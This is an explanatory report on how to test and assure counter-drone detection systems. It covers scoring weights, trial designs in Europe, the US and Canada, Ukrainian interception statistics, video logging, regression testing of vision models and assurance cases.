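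CEN's definition of tracking requires a current position at least once a second. A drone flying at 30 metres per second can move up to 30 m between updates. That update rate may be enough for a map on an operator's screen, but an interceptor in its last seconds of flight needs updates many times faster. Meeting the definition is therefore little evidence that a system can support terminal guidance.

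### How weights reverse a ranking

TNO's method can combine all the measures into one number. Testers convert each result into a score between 0 and 1. Users then weight each measure by how much it matters to them, and the software adds up the weighted scores. Mohamoud and colleagues call this sum the objective function.

A comparison of two systems can depend heavily on the weights given to detection time and false alarms. In a hypothetical example, System A detects drones early but raises many false alarms, while System B detects them later and raises few.

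| Measure | Score of A | Score of B | Weight at a land border | Weight at the depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection range | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Few false alarms | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Unbroken tracking | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total for A** | | | **0.71** | **0.66** |
| **Total for B** | | | **0.68** | **0.70** |

Border guards would choose A and depot staff would choose B, although both looked at the same flights. Moving a tenth of the total weight from range to false alarms is enough to reverse the ranking. A ranks first only if the weight on range is more than four-thirds of the weight on false alarms.

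The weights can reasonably differ between sites, because a border and a depot have different needs. A total score is therefore worthless without its weights, and anyone who sees the results before choosing the weights can choose the winner. Users should set the weights before seeing the results, and the report should include how far the weights could shift before the ranking changed.

The way measurements are converted into scores matters as much as the weights. Suppose A first detects drones at 900 m and B at 600 m, and 1,000 m earns full marks. If the border guards decide that 600 m is enough, both systems score 1.0 for range, and B then wins by 0.88 to 0.76 with the border weights unchanged.

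A weighted sum can also give a high total to a system with a disqualifying weakness. A third system with perfect range and tracking but a score of 0 for false alarms would total 0.70 at the border and rank above B, even though its crew would probably switch it off within a day. To prevent this, testers can first reject any system that fails a "shall" requirement, then calculate totals for the rest.

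CEN gives an example of how people can disagree even without weights. A system that improves a site's security by 50% in a year may satisfy managers, who compare it with the year before, but police officers who expect a level of about 90% may find it inadequate.

### What the European trials left unpublished

COURAGEOUS published nearly everything about its method. The text of CWA 18150 is free, the file format is open, and Mohamoud and colleagues give their formulas and two examples of recorded flight paths. They also report processing output from more than 20 systems in two of the trials, including radars, cameras, radio sensors and combinations of these.

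*Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* does not publish any system's scores because an agreement with the companies keeps the results confidential. It adds that performance data on equipment protecting critical infrastructure is too sensitive to share. *COURAGEOUS* (Borghgraef, Vandewal and De Cubber, 2024) describes a trial on protecting a sea border in which the organisers deliberately did not rank the systems, because they wanted to test the method, not find the best product.

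Confidentiality probably made it easier to recruit companies, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the method worked. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* concludes that the trials confirmed that the method can tell systems apart under varied conditions. But Mohamoud and colleagues only describe evidence that their software read the logs correctly, matched tracks to drones and produced scores. This shows that the calculation works on real data, but not that systems with higher scores protect sites better.

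An earlier simulation came closer to testing this. The TNO team built three simple model systems with known differences, such as a narrower field of view, and ran them through the same calculation. It could then check whether the scores reflected those differences.

The project could also publish, without naming any company, whether the systems that scored well in one country scored well in another, or how much one system's score varied when the same flight was repeated. If the ranking changed completely between sites, a unit would know not to rely on a trial held elsewhere.

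CEN warns that if a company or a user hides data during a test to protect its interests, the results will be wrong or inconsistent. It recommends a data management plan with binding rules, so that the testers can see all the data even if the public cannot.

### Common test data in the United States

In August 2025, the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401) to coordinate counter-drone work. Its director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, told CTC Sentinel (2026) that he wanted to synchronise efforts across the department and share what it learned with other agencies, instead of relying on "pockets of excellence".

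On 10 March 2026, the task force JIATF 401 released standard guidelines for counter-drone trials. ExecutiveGov's *JIATF-401 Adopts Standard Testing Guidelines for Counter-Drone Tech* reports that every evaluation of equipment against small drones must now capture the same core performance data. At the time, only a summary was public, which described baseline criteria for consistent and repeatable tests (DefenseScoop, 2026). According to the Department of War's *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria*, the task force has since released the full unclassified version and wants companies to follow the same framework when they produce test data.

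Common data lets the services compare their results, which they could not do if, for example, the Army recorded the distance at which a radar first detects a drone and the Navy recorded the distance at which an operator confirms it. But a shared list of measurements helps only if everyone defines them in the same way. Definitions can easily differ even within one paper, as TNO's two formulas for the false alarm rate show.

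The military first used the guidelines in May 2026 at Project Flytrap 5.0, an exercise in Lithuania with American, British and Australian forces. Scher (2026), in *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment*, describes how soldiers used more than 20 systems while a team from an Army research command collected data with instruments. All services and the task force's member agencies can see the results. Scher, an officer in the task force, gives no scores, so the article is evidence that the military used the guidelines but not of how well any system worked.

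Falcon Peak, the Arizona trial at which some interceptors only grazed their targets, shows how such data may lead to purchases. Vincent (2026), in *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401's procurement plans after Falcon Peak*, reports that JIATF-401 puts all the results into a central store called a "tech arsenal" and searches them with AI agents. Ross gave the example of asking for a radar that detects small drones between one and four kilometres away and costs no more than $15,000. The software then lists everything tested in the past ten years in order of performance.

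Most of those ten years came before the guidelines, so the older tests may not have measured the same things. Ross acknowledged that the answers are only as good as the data. Carefully designed software would mark which results came from tests that followed the guidelines. Where a test did not measure something, it would leave a gap instead of ranking the system.

Even recent results come from different conditions. A thermal camera that performed well in Lithuania in May might do worse in the Arizona heat, where a warm background leaves less contrast. If one radar detected drones at 3 km in Lithuania and another at 2.5 km in Arizona, the difference could come from the radars, the terrain or the drones. Testers could separate these causes by taking one well-known reference system to every trial. If the reference system's detection range also drops by a similar amount in Arizona, the site explains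 most of the difference.

Ross said the task force would buy some of the equipment shown at Falcon Peak, because it had promised this to the companies that came at their own expense. He expected decisions within "days, not weeks". Vincent's article of 1 October does not name any purchase. Quick decisions suit a war in which drones change every few weeks, but they leave little time to repeat a flight that produced a surprising result. A small first order with further tests would limit the damage if the result was luck.

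The task force also wants systems to share data in a common format. Scher's *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards* (2026) reports that the United States and Britain agreed in March to develop one, and that the task force will require it for entry to its online marketplace. The format is meant to let equipment from different makers work together, and it should also make the systems' logs easier to score.

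### Canada's red team

Canada lets companies plan much of the trial themselves. The Government of Canada's *Counter Uncrewed Aerial Systems (CUAS) 2027 (Urban) Test Plan Template* offers four kinds of site for the 2027 urban trial: a rooftop, a balcony on about the tenth floor, a balcony on about the fifth, and the ground. A red team, which plays the opponent, flies the drones. Several companies can test at the same site against the same flights.

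Each company picks its tests from four lists.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Detector's position | Rooftop, high balcony, middle balcony, ground |
| Drone's approach | Above or below roof height, in view or hidden |
| Movement | Hovering, circling in a small area, flying at the detector |
| Target | Two sizes of small multirotor, two fixed-wing types, a racing-style drone, a mixed swarm |

The lists allow 4 × 4 × 3 × 6 = 288 combinations. A company gets at most five days with seven one-hour tests each, so it can cover at most 35 combinations, or 12%. It can repeat a flight with small changes within the hour. Organisers and companies can also change the plan during the event, for example to follow up an unexpected result.

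This freedom suits development, because a company that suspects its camera loses drones between buildings can spend three days on that problem. It is less suitable for choosing a product, since another company could spend all five days on drones hovering above the rooftops and get excellent results. The template's pass and fail marks apply to the company's plan, not to its equipment. An earlier version, the Government of Canada's *Counter Unmanned Aerial Systems (CUAS) 2024 Test Plan Template*, offered fixed red-team scenarios of increasing difficulty. An army could require every company to attempt the hardest of these and let each company decide how to use the remaining hours.

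The 2027 trial takes place in daylight, apart from one planned evening. A company that wants to test at night has to explain why it cannot infer the results from its daytime flights. That may be a fair question for a radar, but a vision model clearly needs separate night tests because a visible-light camera captures little in the dark and the contrast in a thermal image changes once the walls have cooled.

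### How much of the result comes from the camera

None of these methods fully isolates the vision model. CEN tests systems as users receive them, and explicitly not as individual sensors. TNO treats each system as a black box, so testers see only its output. This makes the method fair to very different designs and means companies do not have to reveal how their software works. TNO scores "components" separately, but these are the functions of detection, tracking and identification. A high identification score may therefore come from the camera or from a radio sensor that recognised the drone's control signal.

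If a company brings only a camera, the black-box test covers only the camera, its mount and its software. For combined systems, Canada's template comes closest to testing a sensor separately, because a company can make a single sensor's range or tracking accuracy one of its test objectives.

A unit can measure how much the camera contributes to the system's performance by disconnecting parts of the system and repeating the flights. As an invented example, suppose testers fly 60 approaches with a quadcopter that transmits to its pilot and 60 with an identical one that follows a stored route in radio silence. An approach counts as a success if the system labels the quadcopter as a drone by the time it is 450 m away.

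| Equipment in use | Transmitting drone | Silent drone |
|---|---|---|
| All sensors | 57 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| All sensors except the camera | 55 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Camera alone, pointed by a live GPS signal from the drone | 45 of 60 | 45 of 60 |

Against the transmitting drone, the system succeeds 95% of the time, but it does almost as well without its camera, so this result is not evidence that the vision model works. Against the silent drone, the camera accounts for 30 of the 36 successes. With perfect pointing, the system succeeds 45 times, which suggests that nine of the failures happened because the radar pointed the camera at the wrong place, and that a better vision model would not have prevented them.

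A trial that uses only commercial drones under radio control can make a weak camera look good, which is why CWA 18150 lists the drone's transmitting power and frequency among the things to record. The test team should also fly radio-silent drones and confirm with a radio receiver that they are silent, because some drones keep sending their position to the pilot even on a stored route.

Fifteen failures remain even when the camera is pointed perfectly. They could come from the lens, the focus, the haze or the model. To find out which, the team has to save the camera's video during the flight and replay it. If a different model finds the drone in 12 of the 15 recordings, the original model was at fault in those 12. If people can't see the drone in the video either, the unit probably needs a better camera.

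The GPS log is too coarse for checking the model's boxes in these recordings. If the logged position is 5 m off to one side, the error at 450 m is about 120 pixels in the depot's camera, while the drone is only 12 pixels wide. People still have to draw the true boxes by hand, although they can use the log to find roughly where to look. A unit therefore needs the flight log as ground truth for the whole system and hand-drawn boxes as ground truth for the vision model.

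Testers can check the "certainty" value in the COURAGEOUS format against real drones in the same way as a detector's confidence score. The result applies to the whole system, and to the vision model's score only if the camera is the only sensor.

### Whether the crew can check the alarms

In most systems a person decides whether an alarm is real, so a trial has to measure that person's decisions as well as the system's alarms. Suppose a system raises 40 alarms in a four-hour watch, ten for drones and 30 for birds and aircraft. The crew checks the video and confirms nine of the drones, but also six of the false alarms. False alarms make up 75% of the alarms the system raises and 40% of those the crew confirms.

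The crew's speed matters as much as its accuracy. If each check takes 12 seconds and three alarms arrive together, the crew finishes the last one after 36 seconds. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers more than a kilometre in that time. Testers can raise the number of alarms step by step until the crew misses too many drones or takes too long. They can do this without new flights by replaying recorded alarms to one crew after another.

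One example objective in Canada's template is to measure the operator's workload and situational awareness while several drones attack. A common tool for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and two other aspects of a task. Testers can use the ratings to spot strain before it leads to mistakes. They can also give the crew a second job, such as answering radio messages, and measure how much the answers slow down when alarms arrive.

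A busy trial can make the crew's work look easier than it is, because drones arriving every few minutes keep the crew alert. On guard duty, the crew may watch an empty sky for six hours before the first drone appears. A trial should include at least a few long, quiet watches, each with a single drone flown at an unannounced time.

Who operates the system also matters. Companies bring their own staff to the Canadian sites, and an engineer who helped write the software may check alarms faster than a soldier with a week's training. At Flytrap, soldiers operated the systems, so their feedback is more useful to an army.

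The crew's check adds little if it only repeats the model's judgement, as it did when van Hamersveld's operators confirmed the wrong object. To test for this, the team can add a few wrong bounding boxes to recorded video and count how many the crew accepts. It can then repeat the test with a crew that also sees the radar track. If the second crew catches more of them, the unit has a reason to show the radar picture next to the video.

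CWA 18150 includes users' opinions of the screen and controls but not a full usability study. Opinions alone can mislead, because a crew may praise a system for giving few alerts without knowing that it missed a third of the drones. At Flytrap, the testers paired the soldiers' comments with instrument data, which can show whether any drones were present when the system gave no alerts.

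## What use in service reveals

An army does not get flight logs for enemy drones, as it does for the drones in a trial. It knows what its sensors picked up, what its crews reported and what exploded, and it has to estimate the rest. Service records are therefore less exact than trial records, but they cover conditions that no test team staged.

### Jets, fog and night shifts

Russia's jet-powered attack drones show how quickly a new type of drone can make old results obsolete. According to General Staff figures in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*, Ukraine's air defences stopped nearly 60% of Geran-4s over three months to October 2026. They had earlier stopped about 95% of conventional Shaheds, the propeller-driven attack drones of Iranian design. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production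 after first kills*, reports that faster drones can cut the time a mobile gun crew has to react from about a minute to six seconds. A crew that needs 12 seconds to check an alarm on video could not finish the check in that time.

Russia also adapts to the interceptors. Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026) describes rear-facing infrared spotlights meant to blind interceptor pilots, and foam-and-plywood decoys that make up about a third of mass attacks. Detecting a decoy counts as a success on any detection benchmark, but the interceptor sent after it is wasted. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, says in Censor.NET's *Ukraine is already successfully intercepting ’Shahed’ drones* (2026) that the other side usually counters a new technology within weeks or months.

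An air force spokesman says in UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* that fog complicates interception, although it also hinders the Russians. Phoenix, who commands drone operations in the National Guard unit Lazar's Group, told Military Times that batteries in freezing weather and tired operators on overnight shifts cause problems, but he considers both easier to solve than the lack of good radar.

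### What the percentages measure

The next table gives interception rates from Ukraine's General Staff, as reported by The Kyiv Independent, Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) and UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

| Period in 2026 | Type of drone | Stopped, out of launched | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months to October | Geran-4 jets | No counts given | Nearly 60% |
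| 29 October to 4 November | Lancet and Molniya | 7,225 of 7,947 | 91% |
| 22 to 28 November | Jet-powered Shaheds | 871 of 1,126 | 77% |
| 22 to 28 November | Other Shaheds and decoys | No counts given | 91% |

These figures come from one side and cover all air defences. In the last week of November, those defences included aircraft, missiles, jammers, gun crews and drones, so the rates do not measure how well any vision model performed.

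The mix of drones also affects the overall rate. Jets made up about 59% of launches in that November week, and the combined rate was 83%. If only 20% had been jets, the same rates for jets and other drones would have given a combined rate of 88%.

The best published counts for interceptor drones alone come from Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi. He said the interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, or about 24 per 100 sorties. But in late 2025 President Zelenskyy put their average success rate at above 60%, and the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine claims a "mission success rate exceeding 60%".

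Both figures could be right. If interceptors found and attacked a target on only 2,500 of the 6,300 sorties, 1,500 kills would be 60% of the attacks. Units may also send two interceptors after one drone, in which case one kill is a 50% success rate per sortie and 100% per target. A buyer can't compare success rates without knowing what counts as an attempt in each.

Other claims give the interceptors' share of all drones destroyed. Romanenko (2026), in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*, quotes an air force colonel who put it at 30% in February. This share can rise even if the interceptors don't improve. If interceptors destroy 300 drones while guns and missiles destroy 700, the interceptors' share is 30%. If ammunition runs short and guns and missiles destroy only 300, the share rises to 50%, although the interceptors still destroy 300.

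Such a share is easy to confuse with a success rate. Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months* quotes defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying that the share of Shaheds "shot down by interceptor drones" had doubled. The headline instead reports a doubling of the overall interception rate, which is possible only if the earlier rate was 50% or less.

### When makers and generals count

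Reported interception counts for Merops, an American interceptor used in Ukraine, appear inconsistent. Military Times' *NATO nations size up an interceptor-drone bazaar where low price is everything* (2026) cites a count of more than 1,000 Shahed-type drones in May. Military Times' *Video purportedly shows Ukrainian unit running down Russian Shahed* (2026) reports that by July a production partner was claiming more than 4,000 Russian drones. The second count may include drones other than Shahed types.

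The July article also quotes a US general who said in November 2025 that Merops accounted for 40% of all Shahed destruction. That is hard to reconcile with the 30% that Ukraine's air force claimed for all interceptor drones three months later. The general's figure may cover only Shahed strike drones, while the air force's may also include decoys. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* estimates that strike drones made up about 60% of launches that December. If defenders shot down strike drones and decoys equally often, 40% of the Shaheds would be 24% of all drones shot down, which would leave only six percentage points for all Ukrainian-made interceptors combined.

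Ukrainian makers' figures need the same care. Drones made by the company General Cherry had 11,473 confirmed hits in March 2026, 5,800 more than in February. That implies about 5,700 hits in February, nearly four times Syrskyi's figure for all interceptors in the country. The company's total therefore probably includes other kinds of target.

Some products perform far worse than their marketing suggests. The head of a Ukrainian charity's air-defence project told LB.ua (2026) that several makers had asked for help testing interceptors that did not even fly properly. By May, the Pentagon had not disclosed the number of Merops engagements in the Middle East or a success rate.

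### Who made the hit, the pilot or the vision system

SkyFall's P1-SUN is the best-described AI-assisted interceptor. DroneXL (2026), summarising a New York Times report, describes a demonstration of the P1-SUN against a replica Shahed. The table compares the P1-SUN with the start-up MaXon's interceptor, which Fedorov described in Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* (2026).

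| Step | SkyFall, in the demonstration | MaXon, as the minister describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Pilot | Operator |
| Flying towards it | Pilot | Software |
| Locking on | Vision system, on the pilot's order | Software |
| Final approach | Vision system | Software |
| Ordering the strike | Pilot, at the end | Operator, at the start |

SkyFall claims "dozens" of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones between November 2025 and June 2026, among thousands of interceptions overall. If that means 60 out of 3,000, the vision system took part in 2% of interceptions, and a success rate for all SkyFall interceptors would mostly reflect how well human pilots performed. The company doesn't give the number of AI-assisted attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate for the vision system from its claim.

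Fedorov said that MaXon's technology automates 95% of the interception process. That figure doesn't measure how often interceptors hit their targets. DroneXL dates the first confirmed combat interceptions to 8 June 2026, in the Kharkiv region. TechRadar's *L'Ukraine a déjà testé au combat ses premiers drones* points out that no independent technical evaluation is public.

Phoenix told Military Times in March that his pilots mostly fly by hand because the AI features "sometimes" don't work. Manual flying can hide the vision system's failures. Suppose the system starts 50 engagements, hits 30 targets and loses its lock on the other 20, and the pilot takes over those 20 and hits eight. Excluding the engagements the pilot took over would give the system a hit rate of 100%, when it hit only 60% of the targets it started on.

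Even the 60% would not show whether the vision system beats a pilot. In SkyFall's demonstration, the pilot handed over only once the target's shape was clear on the screen, when a person might also have hit it easily. A unit could learn more by randomly choosing, at handover, whether the pilot or the software completes the approach.

Some hits may not involve vision. Merops, for example, can home in on a target with radio-frequency sensors when jamming cuts its links, so a kill is not necessarily evidence of how well its camera works.

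### Records that begin with a hit

Ukrainian President Zelenskyy said that drones had struck nearly 820,000 targets in a year and that the military records each strike on video, which helps to verify hits. Video makes it harder to report a false kill, but a list of verified hits leaves out the interceptors that found nothing, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

Published clips are also a selected sample. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* examines a Russian video in which a reconnaissance drone supposedly escapes 16 interceptors. Defence24 thinks the video probably combines footage of several drones, and notes that the clips usually end just as the interceptor arrives. It then treats the video as evidence of Ukrainian success. That conclusion is also too strong, because a clip that ends before impact is consistent with either a hit or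 a miss.

Drones that nobody noticed are missing from the count of launches as well. Comparing the logs of two sensors gives a rough estimate of how many were missed. Suppose a town's radar logs 80 drones in a month, its microphones log 60, and 50 appear in both logs. The microphones detected 50 of the radar's 80, or 62.5%. If they detected the same share of all drones, there were 60 ÷ 0.625 = 96 in total. The two logs together contain 90 drones, so both sensors missed about six. The true number missed is higher if the same quiet, low-flying drones tend to escape both sensors.

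### The Texas airspace closures

Mistaken engagements are also easier to find when someone complains about them. In February 2026, two uses of an anti-drone laser in Texas became public because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed airspace.

Late on 10 February, the FAA announced a ten-day closure of the airspace around El Paso, but lifted it within hours. Bloomberg Government's *US Says Cartel Drone Prompted Brief El Paso Airspace Closure* (2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy spoke of "a cartel drone incursion". Unnamed officials gave reporters a different account, and the Texas Tribune (2026) cites two people who said that the closure came about because the Pentagon had allowed US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to use the laser.

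An official quoted by Boise State Public Radio (2026) said CBP had shot down a suspected cartel drone that now appeared to be a mylar party balloon. One of two sources in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) also called the object a balloon. Fortune (2026), however, reports that the laser hit nothing. The balloon is the best-supported explanation, but it rests on anonymous sources and contradicts the official explanation.

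In the second, clearer case, the military used a laser to shoot down a CBP drone near Fort Hancock on 25 February. In a joint statement quoted in CBS News' *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas*, the Defense Department, CBP and the FAA called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was in military airspace. The FAA then enlarged the closed area around Fort Hancock, according to a news report published by the Office of Senator Duckworth (2026).

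Nothing in these accounts connects a computer-vision model with either engagement. The case concerns identification and coordination between agencies. A good classifier might have recognised a balloon, if its training data included balloons, but it would not have saved the CBP drone or the Switchblade in Ukraine.

On 10 April, the FAA and the Pentagon announced that their joint safety assessment had found that the laser does "not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft", as Bloomberg Government's *Drone-Destroying Laser Doesn’t Pose Threat to Planes, FAA Says* (2026) reports. A laser could meet that standard even if its crew mistakenly fired at a balloon or a friendly drone. To test for those mistakes, a team could release balloons during a trial, or have a neighbouring agency fly its own drone unannounced, and count how often the crew checks before engaging.

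### What to log and for how long

To learn from its misses, a unit has to save evidence before it knows which evidence it will need. For each alarm, the log should include the video, the camera settings, the model's version and threshold, its bounding boxes and scores, and the crew's decision. Someone later adds what the object turned out to be.

Saving video only when the model raises an alarm would leave no record of the drones it missed. Saving a random 1% of the video would hardly help, because at a depot where drones are in view for one minute a day, it would capture only 0.6 seconds of them a day on average. It is better to keep all the video for a few days and permanently save a section whenever radar, an observer or an explosion shows that a drone came past. At 5 megabits per second, one camera produces 54 gigabytes a day, so three days fit easily on an ordinary drive.

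Reviewers can then sort the misses by cause.

| What the saved record shows | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| The drone never entered the picture | Radar cue or camera mount |
| The drone was in the picture, but people can't see it either | Lens, haze or camera |
| People can see it, but the model drew no box | Model or training data |
| The model drew a box with a score below the threshold | Threshold |
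| The crew dismissed a correct alarm | Screen, training or fatigue |
| The crew confirmed the drone, but no interceptor reached it | Interceptor or communications |

A fall in the interception rate does not identify the cause. Antena 3's *Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție* reports an estimate that Ukraine's interception rate against Russian jet-powered drones fell from 77% to about 74% between 14 and 24 October, during a disruption of Starshield, the American satellite service on which many fast interceptors depend. A team that tracked only the rate might have retrained a vision model that was working correctly.

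### Noticing domain shift

The unit compares recent video with the reference dataset to notice domain shift early. Software can track brightness, contrast, sharpness and the size of the bounding boxes without anyone labelling a frame. If the pictures in November are much darker than any in the dataset, the test results may no longer apply, although the detector may still work well.

A drop in confidence scores is another warning. Suppose 20 of 100 drones scored below 0.5 in the acceptance test, and 35 of the latest 100 confirmed drones did. If nothing had changed and the drones were independent, a gap this large would occur about one time in 50. The cause could be haze, a dirty lens or a new kind of drone, so someone has to look at the pictures to find out.

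The unit cannot use the model's scores to find drones that the model never detects, because those drones have no score. It needs a second source, such as radar, to notice these misses. If the camera used to confirm 70% of the radar's drone tracks and now confirms 45%, something has changed in the radar, the camera or the drones. A fall in camera alarms alone could just mean that fewer drones flew.

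### An update that makes one drone harder to find

Once the unit has footage of a new drone, the developer will want to retrain the model. A neural network uses the same weights to recognise every type of drone, so training it on one type can make it worse at recognising another. The developer may also raise the confidence threshold to suppress new false alarms, and the system may then miss faint drones of the older types. Regression testing, which means rerunning the old tests after each change, reveals such losses.

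The table shows invented results for a detector before and after retraining on jet-powered drones.

| Type of drone | Approaches | Found by the old version | Found by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 200 | 194 (97%) | 192 (96%) |
| Propeller-driven fixed-wing | 200 | 190 (95%) | 172 (86%) |
| Jet-powered | 100 | 40 (40%) | 88 (88%) |
| All | 500 | 424 (85%) | 452 (90%) |

The total improves by more than five points, but detection of propeller-driven fixed-wing drones drops by nine. The approach-by-approach comparison used for competing models also shows whether that drop is real. If the new version misses 21 fixed-wing drones that the old one found, and finds three that the old one missed, chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than once in 3,000 tests. For quadcopters, a split of four against two could easily occur by chance.

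Whether the update helps depends on the mix of drones the enemy flies. If 60% are jets, 20% quadcopters and 20% propeller-driven fixed-wing drones, the update raises the share of drones detected from 62% to 89%. If 5% are jets, 35% quadcopters and 60% propeller-driven fixed-wing drones, it lowers the share from 93% to 90%. The current mix may not last, since the enemy can go back to the older type. In the last week of November, about 41% of the drones that Russia launched at Ukraine were still not jets.

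The unit should therefore set a limit on how far detection of each type may fall, for example three percentage points, before it sees the results. An update that breaks the limit goes back to the developer, who can retrain it with more footage of the older drones. If jets are getting through in the meantime, the unit might run both versions side by side and accept more false alarms.

An update that passes on recordings can still fail on live video. The new version can first run on the live feed for a week or two with its alerts off, while the crew keeps using the old one. Reviewers then need to check only the moments when the two versions' outputs differ. The old version should stay installed after the switch so the crew can change back within minutes.

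### Sending battlefield footage back

Ukraine has official channels for giving combat data to developers. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how military authorities can select relevant data from the defence ministry's collection and let companies train models on it in a protected military environment. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (JL, 2026), a repost of the New York Times report, cites Brave1, the government's defence technology hub, as saying that dozens of companies use interception videos to train models to recognise Shaheds.

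Both accounts describe training rather than testing, and the videos that companies receive cannot be used for a sealed test. SkyFall trained its system on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions. Such a collection also over-represents drones that an interceptor reached. A model trained and tested on it could score well and still fail on the drones that crews never find.

The ministry could use the same footage for testing by setting aside a random tenth of each month's engagements before giving companies the rest. It would have to sample from all launches, including those that ended without a target in view, and avoid splitting footage from one engagement between the test set and the companies' share. It could then test each new model version on last month's drones as well as last year's.

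## From evidence to permission to deploy

An assurance case is a written argument that connects evidence from recordings, simulations, flights and service logs to the decision on whether the depot may use the detector. The evidence does not settle that decision by itself. The argument has a main claim, smaller claims that support it, evidence for each, and the assumptions behind the evidence, so that someone who did not run the tests can look for the weak step.

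### One claim and its supports

Suppose the unit wants to claim that "the detector is acceptable for daytime use at this depot". It first has to define "acceptable", which here means detecting a half-metre drone by the time it is 450 m away on at least 95% of approaches, raising at most one false alarm an hour, and leaving the crew enough time to respond. The 200 approaches in the table are those the team sorted by target, range, background and weather. All the figures are invented.

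| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector finds drones in time | 194 of 200 approaches | Future approaches resemble these | Trees in rain |
| False alarms are tolerable | 40 in 72 daytime hours | Birds behave alike all year | The migration season |
| The crew responds within 15 seconds | Slowest of 40 drills took 14 seconds | Drones fly at 30 m/s | Jet-powered drones |
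| The crew notices untested conditions | A contrast alarm worked in 20 of 20 trials | Someone acts on the alarm | Rain that starts during a watch |
| The unit runs the version it tested | Matching file hashes | Nobody changed the camera | A replacement lens |

The evidence on false alarms is reasonable. There were 40 in 72 hours, or 0.56 an hour, and the upper 95% confidence limit is about 0.72 an hour if the alarms were independent. If one flock of gulls caused 25 of them in an afternoon, they were not independent and that limit is too low.

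The evidence on detection does not support the claim. The detector found all 145 drones that flew against the sky, which supports a rate of at least 98% for a similar mix of approaches. Against dry trees it found 39 of 41, which supports only about 85%, and against wet trees it found 10 of 14. Further flights against the sky would improve the average but add no evidence about detection against trees. The unit could narrow the claim to drones seen against the sky, but it expects 60% of drones to appear in front of trees, so the narrower claim would cover only 40% of expected approaches. The commander needs to see that figure before signing.

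A reviewer should also check whether the main claim could be false even if every row is true. None of the five rows covers friendly drones. The detector could find a returning friendly drone in time, the crew could respond in 14 seconds, and the unit would shoot down its own aircraft. The case needs another row, with evidence that flight plans or radio identification reach the crew before it decides whether to fire.

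People who want a system approved tend to write cases that recommend approval. Fourteen people died when a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. One precaution is to ask someone outside the project to argue against approval.

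### A detector built towards an aviation standard

Civil aviation has gone furthest in specifying what evidence a learned component needs. ED-324/ARP6983, a joint project of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE, covers the development and approval of aeronautical products that contain AI. It is a process standard, so it specifies the steps to follow and the records to keep, and each project chooses its own performance figures.

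Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues applied part of a draft of it to a drone detector in *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024). They work at the French company CS Group and the research institutes IRT Saint Exupéry and ONERA. Their system uses a camera to confirm what a radar has found, at distances up to 800 m.

The team began with the operational design domain. Experts wrote scenarios, such as a half-metre drone approaching an urban site from 450 m at 2 pm on a clear winter day. The limits the team derived from these scenarios include drone type (quadrotors and birotors), size (0.5 to 1 m across), time of day (6 am to 10 pm) and weather (sunny to slightly cloudy). Fixed-wing attack drones are outside these limits. At 1 m/s, the drone in the example scenario would take seven and a half minutes to arrive, compared with 15 seconds for the drone in the depot's calculations.

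The team treated distant aeroplanes and helicopters as rare outliers, and suggested keeping them rare by not installing the system near airports. An army could rarely accept that condition, since its own aircraft fly near the places it defends. If it adopted the detector, its assurance case would have to include the assumption that no aircraft are nearby, which would be false at many bases.

Next, the team translated the conditions into properties of the picture, such as brightness and the size and position of the drone. This revealed that 70% of the drones in the original data sat in a narrow area at the centre of the frame, although the domain included drones anywhere in it. A detector trained on that data might have learned to associate drones with the centre and missed one entering from the side.

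To correct this, the team surrounded each picture with copies of background and cut out a 640-by-640 window with the drone at a random position. The team also changed the brightness, combined pictures into mosaics and pasted drones onto new backgrounds. The final dataset was more than three times as large as the original. The new pictures corrected the problem with drone positions but showed no new drones or flights.

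Belcaid and colleagues split their data into training, validation and test sets after cropping the original images. They do not mention keeping all crops of one original in the same set, so data leakage could have inflated the test scores. A reviewer can find this kind of gap when a team documents its process.

The requirements also have gaps. The model must classify objects with at least 90% accuracy in the two nearer zones and 80% in the farthest, but "accuracy" has no natural definition for a detector. Another requirement limits the "non missed UAV rate" to less than 20%. The team presumably meant the rate of missed drones, but the requirement as written forces the detector to miss more than 80% of them, so an engineer could verify that a useless detector meets it.

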